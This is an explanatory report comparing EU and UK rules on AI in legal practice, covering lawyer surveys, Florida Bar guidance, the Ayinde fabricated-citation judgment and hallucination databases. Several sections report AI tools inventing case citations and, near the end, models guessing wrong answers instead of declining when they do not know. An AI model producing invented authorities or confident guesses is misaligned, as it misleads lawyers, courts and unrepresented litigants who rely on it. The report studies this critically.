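# Strict rules for AI in legal services and courts, with the EU and UK approaches compared

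## How lawyers and courts use AI and who regulates them

Lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, draft documents and summarise long files. Members of the public ask chatbots about their debts and landlords, and some judges use the same tools for paperwork. Most of these tools use generative AI, software that writes new text in reply to a request, and nearly all of its growth in legal work has come since 2023. Legislators, regulators and judges are still working out the rules, and many lawyers want them to be strict. The European Union has a general statute on AI, while the United Kingdom has left the matter to its existing regulators and courts.

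### What AI does in legal work

Research is the most common use of AI among UK legal professionals. Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* reports that 69% use it for research, 62% for summarising documents, 53% for drafting and 53% for document review, which means reading through contracts or an opponent's papers for particular points. One in ten respondents said they depend on AI to do their job.

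Those answers come from a mid-2026 survey of 543 people by LexisNexis, a company that sells legal databases and AI tools. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* put overall use at 94%. The company has an interest in a high number, and people who already like such tools may be more likely to respond. Clio, another legal technology company, found 89% use among more than 500 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland, according to the Law Gazette. Lawyers' own organisations give lower figures. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier, and the Law Society's *The legal sector needs clarity more than flexibility* (2026) put the share of lawyers at two-thirds in January. The figures also come from different countries and months, so the sponsors' interests may not explain the whole gap. A fair reading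 is that between two-thirds and nine-tenths of lawyers use AI.

The growth in generative AI use is clearer than its exact level. Goodman (2024) reported that in two earlier LexisNexis surveys, the share of UK respondents who used generative AI at least monthly rose from 11% in July 2023 to 26% by early 2024.

Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT, a general chatbot, and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the most popular product made for lawyers. In Clio's survey, 81% of firms said they tell clients about AI at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients recalled hearing about it from their lawyer. Both figures can be right, since the 81% includes firms that tell clients only occasionally, and clients may forget being told.

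Chatbots can also be used to prepare evidence, for example by a lawyer turning interview notes into a witness statement, the written account a witness gives to the court, or by an expert drafting a report. Judges can use AI to summarise the parties' papers, and the judiciary of England and Wales has issued guidance on AI to its members.

Some people use AI in place of a lawyer, including litigants in person, who are parties to a court case without a lawyer. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, published two research reports on such tools in June. In *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, its chief executive, Richard Orpin, argued that the tools could be transformative for people who cannot afford advice, but that the basic safeguards they expect are largely absent. Practising lawyers are more pessimistic,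 and 77% of the LexisNexis respondents said that AI is causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law. Lawyers are well placed to see such errors, but they mostly meet people whom a chatbot has answered badly.

### Why a language model can invent a case

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment, based on a very large body of text it has processed. Case citations have a rigid form: the names of the parties, a year, an abbreviation for the court and a serial number. A model that has processed thousands of them can produce a string with every part in place, along with reasoning in a judge's style. This process does not check whether the case exists. For a famous case, the most likely continuation is usually the real citation, because it appears so often in the training text. On an obscure point, the training text has few examples,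 but the most likely continuation is still something that looks like a citation. Invented output like this is usually called a "hallucination". Fabricated citations are the kind that matters most in court. These are references to nonexistent cases, statutes or quotations that an AI tool produced and someone presented as real.

Generative AI invents cases mainly because it produces likely text, which may not be true. Matt Hervey, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, was partly right when he told Goodman that it is "statistical not deterministic", but even a deterministic model that always chose the most likely word would invent cases.

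Products made for lawyers reduce the problem by searching a legal database first and having the model write from the documents found. The reader can then open the source, and needs to, because the model can still misdescribe a real judgment. LexisNexis found that 81% of lawyers feel more comfortable with AI that works from legal sources, but that the share who worry about inaccurate output rose from 57% in early 2024 to 83% in mid-2026. The company, which sells legal material and so has a commercial interest in the explanation, attributes the rise to doubts about the quality of the underlying material. Lawyers may instead have used the tools enough to catch their mistakes, or have read about colleagues who failed to catch them.

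### The duties that lawyers already owe

A solicitor in England and Wales who files a fabricated citation breaks rules that existed before ChatGPT. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors there, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). The SRA responded in August with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which applies the existing codes of conduct to AI and adds no new duties.

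Solicitors must provide a competent service and are responsible for their work however they prepare it, so they cannot excuse an error by blaming the software. They must not mislead the court and may make only properly arguable points. The SRA takes this to mean that solicitors should be sure that every authority they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and supports their argument.

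A solicitor who manages others remains accountable for their work, so a partner who lets a junior's false citation through may also be in breach of these duties. The firm must also have systems to control the risk.

Lawyers can breach their duty of confidentiality even when an AI tool's output contains no errors. Typing a client's letter into a chatbot may disclose it to the company that runs the chatbot. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals among other things, equated using an open tool such as ChatGPT with publishing the letter on the internet. If so, the client may also permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of the other side's hands. The SRA takes a more qualified view, that the risk depends on the provider's terms, settings and technical design, and that a paid subscription does not by itself remove it.

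Barristers, the specialist courtroom advocates, have a separate regulator that took the same approach. The Bar Standards Board (2026) issued guidance in May on how its existing handbook applies to AI. The law firm Spencer West observed in *The BSB's new AI guidance* (2026) that there is no "AI exception" to anything barristers already do, and that the regulator expects even those who never use AI to understand it.

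The SRA calls its method "outcomes-focused", meaning that it sets the standard and leaves solicitors to decide how to meet it. Such rules stay useful as technology changes. Catriona Wolfenden, a partner at the firm Weightmans, argued in 2024 that a framework should not name specific technologies because they soon become obsolete. But a solicitor cannot be certain beforehand how much checking is enough. The Law Society raised this problem in January 2026, when the government asked for views on an "AI Growth Lab", a proposed scheme for trying out AI products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The Law Society wanted to keep the current regulation of legal services and get clearer answers on data security, oversight and liability.

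### Who makes the rules

The Law Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and lawtech* describes the society as the independent professional body for solicitors, whom it represents and supports. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) is their regulator, which licenses and disciplines them. For barristers, the Bar Council is the professional body and the Bar Standards Board is the regulator.

A solicitor who disregards the SRA's warning notice risks disciplinary action. The Bar Council's note on generative AI, revised in November 2025, has no such force of its own, although the law firm Hogan Lovells pointed out that the Bar Council presents it as reflecting current professional expectations. Professional bodies also lobby. The Bar Council told the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, that it saw no need for new court rules on lawyers' use of AI.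 Whether a professional body asks for strict rules or none, it represents people whom the rules would bind and whose income they might protect.

In Scotland and Northern Ireland, by contrast, the solicitors' law societies both represent and regulate their members, as do many state bars in the United States. Each of the three UK jurisdictions also has its own courts and procedural rules. A rule from the SRA or the civil courts in London therefore applies only in England and Wales, and "the UK approach" to AI in law mostly means the English and Welsh one.

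Several sets of rules govern AI in law. General AI law applies to those who build or deploy AI in any trade. Professional rules apply to lawyers, whatever tool they use. Court rules apply to anyone who comes before the court, including litigants in person, whom no professional regulator can discipline. The professional and court rules might not cover a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction and never goes to court. In England and Wales, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, because it is not a reserved legal activity, which only authorised persons may carry out. The tenant is then left with consumer law, data protection law and any general AI law.

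The EU regulates AI in general through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended in July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, which include some systems for courts, are allowed under strict duties. Limited-risk uses carry mainly transparency duties. The Act imposes few or no duties on the rest, which the Commission says is most AI.

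The UK still had no such statute in early December 2026, though ministers sounded less sure about this than before. Computer Weekly reported in February that at least 13 regulators had remits that touch on AI, none of them dedicated to it. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, called for an AI Bill and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). A government spokesperson said in the same week that nobody should assume the existing framework will always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In its formal reply to the committee on 20 November, the government nonetheless stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

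Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed international guardrails for the most advanced AI and announced a Cabinet committee on the subject (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that international agreement would come before any domestic AI Bill, which had no timetable. These plans mainly concern the developers of the most powerful systems, so a solicitor using an AI research tool would notice little change.

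### How to tell whether a rule is strict

Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties on uses of AI that could do more harm. The AI Act sorts uses into risk levels in advance. The SRA also asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", but it leaves each firm to judge the risk and holds the firm responsible afterwards if it judged poorly. A lawyer may find the SRA's version lighter day to day but much heavier after a mistake.

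"Strict" is too vague a word for comparing rules, so strictness here means how much a rule demands on five points: whom it binds, what triggers it, what it requires, whether it applies before or after the use of AI, and the penalty. For example, one could compare the solicitor's duty to check every citation, as the SRA describes it, with a hypothetical court rule that bans AI from witness statements without exceptions.

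| Point | Duty to check every citation | Ban on AI in witness statements |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Solicitors and their firms: **light** | Everyone who prepares a statement for that court, litigants in person included: **heavy** |
| What triggers it | Any authority put before the court, with or without AI: **heavy** | Any use of AI, but in one kind of document: **medium** |
| What it requires | Confirming that the case is real, relevant and supports the argument: **medium** | Doing without AI altogether: **heavy** |
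| Before or after the use | After the use, before filing: **light** | Before the use: **heavy** |
| Penalty | Professional discipline, costs, possibly contempt of court: **heavy** | The court may refuse the statement or order costs: **medium** |

The ban is stricter on three points and the duty to check on two. The totals don't mean much, because there is no common measure for comparing a wider reach with a harsher penalty. But the table does separate two things a lawyer might want from "strict" regulation. One is freedom to use the tools, with serious consequences for carelessness. The other is a ban that applies to everyone, including those who would use the tools carefully.

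The two rules also guard against harms that differ in how easy they are to detect. A reader can easily catch a fabricated citation after the fact by searching for the case in a database. But if software has smoothed or filled in a witness's account, a lawyer who reads it afterwards may have nothing to compare it with, and by then the witness may have come to believe the new version. That is a reason for a rule that applies before the software is used. Whether it justifies a complete ban depends on proportionality, which requires that a rule serve a legitimate aim, be suited to that aim, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits.

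## Florida lawyers who want AI closely regulated

In 2024 the Florida Bar surveyed a random sample of its members about generative AI, and 79% of respondents said it should be "very closely regulated in the legal profession". The Bar represents the state's lawyers but also investigates complaints against them, so respondents were answering their own regulator. The result is good evidence that Florida lawyers were uneasy about AI, but much weaker evidence that they wanted any particular rule.

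### Who answered the survey

The Florida Bar emailed a questionnaire to 3,140 members and received about 720 replies (23%), with a margin of error of just over 3%, according to The Florida Bar News' *Florida Lawyers on AI*. Of the respondents, 82% expected AI to have a significant impact on the profession within five to ten years, 70% had major concerns about its use in legal practice, and 63% did not trust AI systems to make important decisions even with a lawyer overseeing them.

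Most respondents (80%) did not use generative AI in their practice. Only 11% used ChatGPT, the most popular tool, even occasionally, and 4% used Lexis+ AI, a product for lawyers. About a third (32%) rated their understanding of generative AI as good or excellent.

A random sample of the whole membership is a better starting point than most surveys of lawyers and AI, many of which come from companies that sell the tools. But the 3% margin covers only random sampling error, and the 77% who never replied may think differently. Such a low response rate is normal for the Florida Bar, whose *2018 Law Office Economics Survey Results* (2021) record a rate of 21%. The majority would disappear across the whole sample only if fewer than about 41% of the non-respondents favoured close regulation. That seems unlikely, particularly as this was a general survey of members' opinions, so lawyers with strong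 views on AI had no special reason to answer it. The true figure could still differ noticeably from 79%.

### What the 79% wanted

Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, report that 79% of Florida lawyers believe "very strict regulation" is needed. They attribute the quotation to the Bar, but the Bar's phrase was "very closely regulated". The two differ because a regulator can watch a practice closely and still permit almost all of it. The Bar's phrase doesn't specify who should regulate, which uses of AI need rules or what the penalties should be. It refers to the legal profession, but that could mean either that the rules should bind lawyers or that lawyers should write them.

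Zhang and Xu also attribute lawyers' caution to their deep legal knowledge, which they think makes AI's limits easier to see. Lawyers know what good legal reasoning looks like, but most of the Florida respondents had little chance to compare it with what AI produces.

Most of the 79% who wanted close regulation did not use AI. If 79 of every 100 respondents wanted close regulation and 80 did not use AI, at least 59 non-users must have wanted it, or about three-quarters of the 79. The published totals are consistent with all of the users wanting close regulation, or none of them. Non-users' views still count, since a lawyer may avoid AI because of its risks, and may have to deal with an opponent who uses it badly. But non-users are less well placed to judge which uses need a rule.

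Some respondents may have wanted rules that already existed. Only 49% knew of Rule 2.515, the Florida court rule on what lawyers vouch for when they sign a filing. 70% knew little or nothing about whether the state's evidence rules deal adequately with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

Lawyers with different views could have agreed that AI needs very close regulation. In comments that the Bar published, one lawyer expected more conduct rules, more power to investigate and much heavier penalties, "in order to deter". Another thought AI could be useful for basic drafting if a lawyer then checked and edited the result.

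### Whether views have changed since

The Bar does not appear to have published a newer figure on regulation, although The Florida Bar's *Results of the 2015 Membership Opinion Survey* (2016) describes a survey every two years. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that a repeat would reach a different group. Most Texas lawyers now use AI, for example, so a new survey there would mostly reach users. The State Bar of Texas found that 59% of Texas lawyers who choose not to use AI gave ethical concerns as a reason, more than gave any other.

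NY Daily Record (2026) reported on a Thomson Reuters survey in which 52% of legal professionals felt excited or hopeful about AI and 42% felt hesitant or concerned. Over one year, the share who saw AI's effect on the unauthorised practice of law (doing lawyers' work without a licence) as a major threat rose from 36% to 50%. This concern could lead lawyers to support strict rules for chatbots that advise the public. Such rules would protect the public from bad advice and also protect lawyers from competition.

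The Bar has moved towards promoting AI. In June 2026 it became the first state bar to give its members free access to a legal AI tool, according to The Florida Bar News' *Week of June 29th, 2026* (2026). The tool's maker, Clio (2026), offers them four months of unlimited use and limited access after that. The Bar can still regulate AI closely, but it now has a partner with an interest in light rules. The deal is weak evidence of what members want, since the Bar's leaders could have agreed to it whether or not members had changed their minds.

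### Who should make the rules

The Florida figure doesn't show whether lawyers want the profession or the government to regulate AI, but Thomson Reuters asked lawyers about this in 2024 surveys. In the UK, 48% of lawyers in firms and 50% of in-house lawyers thought the profession should manage its own use of AI, while 36% and 44%, respectively, supported government regulation (Dino, 2024, *UK lawyers prefer self-regulation over government control for AI use*). In the US and Canada, only 26% wanted government regulation.

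A second Thomson Reuters survey that year found higher UK support for government regulation, at 49%, and 67% support for regulation by professional bodies. Each figure includes the 18% who wanted both, according to IT Supply Chain's *49% of UK lawyers say there should be government regulation of AI*. So 49% wanted professional bodies alone, 31% wanted government alone and about 2% wanted neither. Since the surveys took place in the same year, the difference in support for government regulation may have more to do with how each one phrased the question than with any change of mind. In both surveys, more UK lawyers favoured regulation by professional bodies than by government.

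The second survey listed the Law Society and the Bar Council as examples of bodies that might regulate AI, although neither is a regulator. Some respondents may have been thinking of the actual regulators, while others may have wanted their own representatives to write the rules, a much more self-interested position.

Lawyers have a principled reason to prefer their own regulators. They often act for people against the state, and a government that controls their tools could make that harder. But a profession may write rules that suit its members better than their clients. Self-regulation can still be close regulation, so an American lawyer could want AI closely regulated, like the 79% in Florida, and also be among the large majority that did not ask for government rules. However, the surveys had different respondents, and nobody has shown that those in Florida thought this way.

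Thomson Reuters also has an interest in the answers because it sells Westlaw and CoCounsel. Scottish Legal News' *UK lawyers back self-regulation of AI use* notes that the company commissioned the first survey. Its product chief for legal technology, Kriti Sharma, said that regulation helps create the trust needed for widespread adoption. In the second survey, 59% of respondents supported certifying AI tools and 42% supported having regulators audit their algorithms. Certification could protect lawyers from bad products, but it would also favour large suppliers that can afford the process. I would trust the preference for regulation by the profession over government more than the support for certification, because Thomson Reuters has less to gain from that preference.

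### The confidentiality argument

Confidentiality gives lawyers a strong argument for strict rules on AI. Clients who fear that a secret will get out may keep it from their lawyer. According to the official comment on Florida's confidentiality rule, lawyers need clients to speak frankly, even about embarrassing or legally damaging matters, to advise them well and talk them out of breaking the law. The company behind an AI tool may store what a lawyer types. Some tools are also "self-learning", meaning that they use what users type to shape later answers, so they might reveal one client's information to a stranger.

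A leak like this can't be undone, and it is hard to notice because nobody in court sees what a lawyer typed into a chatbot. It harms the client, who may not know that the lawyer uses AI at all. Penalties are a weak deterrent when few breaches come to light, so here, as with witness statements, there is a case for rules that apply before the lawyer uses the tool, such as a duty to vet it, a duty to obtain consent or a ban on some products. Many lawyers share the worry. In the first Thomson Reuters survey, 68% named data security as a barrier to using generative AI more, behind inaccurate answers at 74%.

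The main objection is that lawyers already send client secrets to outside companies whenever they use email or online storage. The new risk is that some AI tools learn from what users type, but even those tools are much more likely to repeat text they have processed many times than a letter they processed once. A leak is more likely to come from a security breach at the provider or a court order to hand over stored files, and lawyers already manage both risks with online storage. The confidentiality argument therefore supports strict rules on which tools may receive client information, but not restrictions on research questions that contain no client facts or on tools that run entirely on the firm's own computers.

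### The duties in Opinion 24-1

In January 2024, before the Bar published the survey, its Board of Governors unanimously approved *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion 24-1* (2024), which permits lawyers to use generative AI as long as they meet their existing duties. The opinion covers confidentiality, oversight, fees and advertising.

*Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI*, published by CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators, lists the questions the governors wanted answered. The first was whether a lawyer must get a client's informed consent to use generative AI. Florida's rules already forbid lawyers to reveal client information without informed consent, with exceptions, most commonly for disclosure reasonably necessary to serve the client. The opinion recommends getting consent anyway before using an outside company's program if doing so would disclose confidential information.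 It does not require consent if the tool discloses nothing to outsiders.

*AI in the Scales of Justice*, an article by a Florida judge (Baggé-Hernández, 2025), describes the opinion as requiring lawyers to obtain consent when they use AI tools in a client's case. The actual rule is much less strict.

Even with consent, lawyers have to find out how long the program keeps data, who it shares them with and whether it learns from them. The Bar also applies its earlier advice on online storage. Lawyers should make sure that the provider has an enforceable duty to keep information confidential and will tell them about a breach or a legal demand for the data. They should also look into its security and find out whether it claims any rights over what they submit. The Bar follows an older opinion on overseas paralegals in saying that the need for consent should generally match the degree of risk.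 Like the SRA's approach, this is risk-based regulation in which the lawyer judges the risk.

The opinion compares overseeing generative AI to supervising an inexperienced or overconfident assistant who is not a lawyer. The lawyer must verify all the AI's research and remains responsible for the result. Firms need policies on its use. A lawyer may not delegate to AI anything that could count as practising law, such as negotiating a claim, or that requires the lawyer's personal judgment.

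A chatbot that greets potential clients on a firm's website may collect facts, as a human assistant may, but should leave legal advice to the lawyer. In Florida a lawyer-client relationship can depend on what the client reasonably believes, so an overly welcoming chatbot might create one without the lawyer's knowledge.

The fee rules bar lawyers from charging for hours AI saves them. A lawyer may pass on the actual cost of using AI for a client, but must tell the client beforehand, preferably in writing. A lawyer who cannot work out the cost for each client must treat the subscription as overhead and may not divide it among clients' bills. Lawyers may charge for time spent on research for a particular case, but not for time spent learning the basics of the software. The opinion suggests flat or contingent fees as a way to share the savings with clients.

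Clients may find it hard to tell whether lawyers follow these rules. In Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026), a survey of more than 750 legal professionals, four in ten law firm respondents said their firm does not disclose lawyers' AI use on client bills. This does not necessarily break the Florida rules, which require notice only when the lawyer charges for the AI itself. But a client who sees only the hours billed cannot easily check whether AI shortened the work.

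On advertising, lawyers must make clear to potential clients when they are talking to an AI program. Lawyers may advertise that they use AI, but may claim theirs is better than another firm's only if the claim is objectively verifiable.

RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from a Florida law firm, explains that the opinion is advisory and that the Bar's disciplinary bodies cannot base a case on it. The rules it is based on are binding, so a lawyer who leaks a client's file through a chatbot can face discipline for breaching confidentiality, and the opinion makes it harder to claim not to have known the rules. The opinion explains existing duties in detail but adds almost no new ones, so it offers little new regulation to those who wanted AI "very closely regulated."

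### Binding rules since 2024

Later that year the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Amendments to Rules Regulating The Florida Bar* (2024), added warnings about generative AI to the comments on the rules for competence, confidentiality and supervision, but left the text of those rules largely unchanged. Under the confidentiality comment, a lawyer who made reasonable efforts to prevent a leak has not broken the duty to protect information if one happens anyway. The test for reasonable efforts is close to a proportionality test, with factors such as how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without further safeguards, what those safeguards would cost and how much they would hinder the lawyer's work.

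The Bar had published the draft for comment, and nobody responded. Lawyers may have been content with it or too busy to write, but their silence gives little sign of a strong demand for stricter rules. *Florida Takes a Measured Approach to Ethical Guardrails on Generative AI*, from EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, praised the court for making only necessary changes and warned that excessive regulation can stifle innovation.

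The Supreme Court of Florida went further in May 2026, after several local courts had begun to require AI declarations. *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) sets out a new rule that makes everyone who signs a filing vouch that the legal authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. The rule applies to people without a lawyer as well as lawyers, whether or not they used AI. A judge can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case. An accompanying order forbids local courts to require AI declarations, because the court wanted one rule for the whole state.

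The rule therefore regulates results more strictly than tools. Some American judges thought even this was unnecessary. The Florida Bar reported in 2024 that one federal appeals court had found that existing rules already let it punish lawyers for citing invented cases.

The Bar is now considering firmer limits for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. Under a proposed advisory opinion, agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions (pretrial questioning of witnesses under oath), Robert (2026) reported on 3 December in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. Opinion 24-1 already bans negotiating, but agents can now reach more information. The Bar's example is an agent that manages a lawyer's calendar and sets other agents to read emails and record meetings, so that a simple task exposes a great deal of client information.

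Lawyers would also have to tell clients when an agent is recording their conversations. They should also warn clients that chats they have on their own with an outside AI service may not be privileged. The Bar's ethics committee votes on the proposal in the second week of December, and a final vote is likely in the spring. Even if the governors approve it, the Bar can only have lawyers warn clients about those chats, because it has no authority over what clients type into a chatbot or over the company that runs it.

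## Fabricated citations in court

The Florida rule on signed filings deals with fabricated citations. The leading English decision on them is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two senior judges considered that case together with an unrelated one, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In both, lawyers had cited invented cases in court, and the judges concluded that professional guidance alone does not prevent this. The evidence since then supports one new rule, requiring everyone, with or without a lawyer, to confirm that the cases they cite exist, but gives much less support to stricter rules on lawyers' use of AI.

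### What the lawyers filed

Mr Ayinde wanted Haringey council in London to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need for housing. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that do not exist. One carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law requires councils to provide housing during a review, when it only allows them to.

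The council's solicitor wrote twice to say that nobody could find the cases. The law centre that had hired the barrister sent a reply she had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them. At a hearing in April 2025 she told the judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, that she had dragged one reference across from her own list of cases, and he understood her to say that she kept photocopies of the cases in a box. He rejected this because she could not have photocopied a case that did not exist, but he could not tell whether she had used AI.

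She later told the High Court that she had not used AI. The evening before the hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI summaries in her search results without realising what they were. By then she had deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice. The court also learned that she had cited invented cases in a second housing dispute.

In Al-Haroun, a client claiming £89.4 million from a bank did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor copied the results into a witness statement without checking them. The client's and the solicitor's papers contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for. One invented decision was attributed to the judge handling the application. The High Court thought it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied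 on his client for legal research.

### What the court could do and what it did

The judges said the court can criticise a lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay the costs the misconduct caused (a wasted costs order), strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator, start proceedings for contempt of court or call in the police. Contempt carries up to two years in prison, and perverting the course of justice, the crime the police would investigate, carries up to life. The judges said that public criticism alone would rarely be enough and that a referral to the regulator would usually be right.

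Submitting false material is contempt only if the lawyer knows it is false or does not honestly believe it is true. The solicitor in Al-Haroun had believed his client, so he was not in contempt. The judges thought the barrister had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement. Either would be contempt, so the court could have started proceedings against her.

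The High Court chose not to start contempt proceedings against the barrister because the facts would have been hard to settle that way, the people who trained and supervised her might share the blame, and she was very junior and had already faced public criticism. The judges warned other lawyers not to treat the decision as a precedent. The penalties were modest. Mr Justice Ritchie had already ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and the High Court referred her, the law centre's solicitor and Mr Al-Haroun's solicitor to their regulators.

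The judges also quoted earlier warnings to the profession in guidance from the Bar Council, both regulators and the judiciary, some of it from 2023, and concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient". They sent the judgment to the professional bodies and asked them to consider urgently what else to do. They told heads of chambers (barristers' shared offices) and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and said that in future cases the court would ask whether they had. This makes the existing duty stricter because it puts pressure on people who had no part in preparing the document.

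### What the regulators did next

Neither regulator appears to have announced a decision about these lawyers in the eighteen months since. The Bar Standards Board published general guidance eleven months after the judgment, and the SRA published a general warning notice fourteen months after it. Both documents apply existing duties to AI, so they mostly add to the guidance that the judges had found insufficient, although a solicitor who ignores a warning notice is easier to discipline.

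Lawyers who are disciplined can face severe penalties. Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears the most serious cases against solicitors, struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations to defend himself before it. He was already facing a disciplinary case, so his punishment gives little idea of what a careless first offender can expect.

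Lawyers in England continued to cite invented cases after the judgment. In a High Court dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting. A senior Crown prosecutor also cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to the extract in guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. If so, lawyers can use AI without intending to, a danger also raised by the Ayinde barrister's late suggestion about search summaries.

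### How many cases there are

The best-known early case is Mata v Avianca (2023), in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has since built a public database of such decisions from around the world. It held 2,334 decisions on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

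The latest breakdown is from 12 October, when the total was 2,184 cases. Vaquill, a company that sells American legal data, counted 1,492 from the United States, or 68%. The other 692 came from dozens of countries. Litigants in person accounted for 885 of the American cases, lawyers for 587, and others, such as experts, judges or prosecutors, for about 20.

Lawyers make up a smaller share in the UK. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 UK incidents to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. The difference may arise because 45% of the incidents were in employment tribunals or the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer. A narrower search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026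 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, including AI-generated witness statements.

These totals give only a limited picture of fabricated citations in court. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. It misses fabricated citations that nobody noticed, or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge wrote about them. American cases are probably overrepresented because American court records are easier to search. Lee warns that an entry in the UK collection does not establish that anyone used AI.

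The database also can't show what fraction of filings prepared with AI contain fabrications, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. In July 2025, when the database held 206 cases, Charlotin suspected that there were "many, many, many more", as MPR News (2025) reported. Charlotin now says there are not that many, all things considered. Both statements can be true, because the real number could be several times the recorded one and still be small compared with the number of documents courts receive. Charlotin offers a tool that checks citations and would benefit if people thought the problem was large, which makes the calmer view more credible.

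It is less clear whether the problem is shrinking. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to 23 November. The recent figures will rise, because Charlotin is still finding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, but only 117 of all its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Late additions could remove some of the 19% fall from the first quarter to the third. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they concern, so the counts are a weak guide to what people are filing now.

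*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority, says that the number of cases keeps growing and cites a total of 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026. Annual counts are better evidence of growth, because a running total can only rise. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October. Even if the rate fell modestly during 2026, the year was still much worse than 2025.

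### How often the tools are wrong

Tests of AI tools show how many errors the tools make, whereas the court cases come only from errors that people failed to catch.

In the best-known test of AI products made for lawyers, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, using a method they had fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Some suppliers had marketed such products as free of hallucinations.

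These tools search real databases, so the typical error is a real case that does not support the claim. A rate of 17% therefore does not mean that one citation in six refers to a case that does not exist. If errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions at that rate and checks none of the answers has about an 84% chance of missing at least one error.

General chatbots did worse in an earlier study. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about American federal court cases. Comparing the 58% with the 17%, as people often do, gives only a rough guide to what a legal database adds, because the two studies used different questions. Both studies also tested models that are now several generations old.

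*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that the share of invented citations did not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. *Commit or Abstain?* reports the same pattern over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, now about a year old, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Charlotin, by contrast, credits better models and tools for the recent fall in court cases over invented citations. Web search could explain both findings, because models may remember citations no better than before but look up more of them before answering.

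The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). Its earlier figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", October 2026).

These percentages measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest is wrong about 6% of the time, as is a model that knows only half the answers and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The test does not measure legal research, but it is relevant to obscure points of law, where the model is least likely to know the answer and the lawyer is least likely to notice a false one. The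 differences between suppliers are also large enough to matter to a firm choosing a tool.

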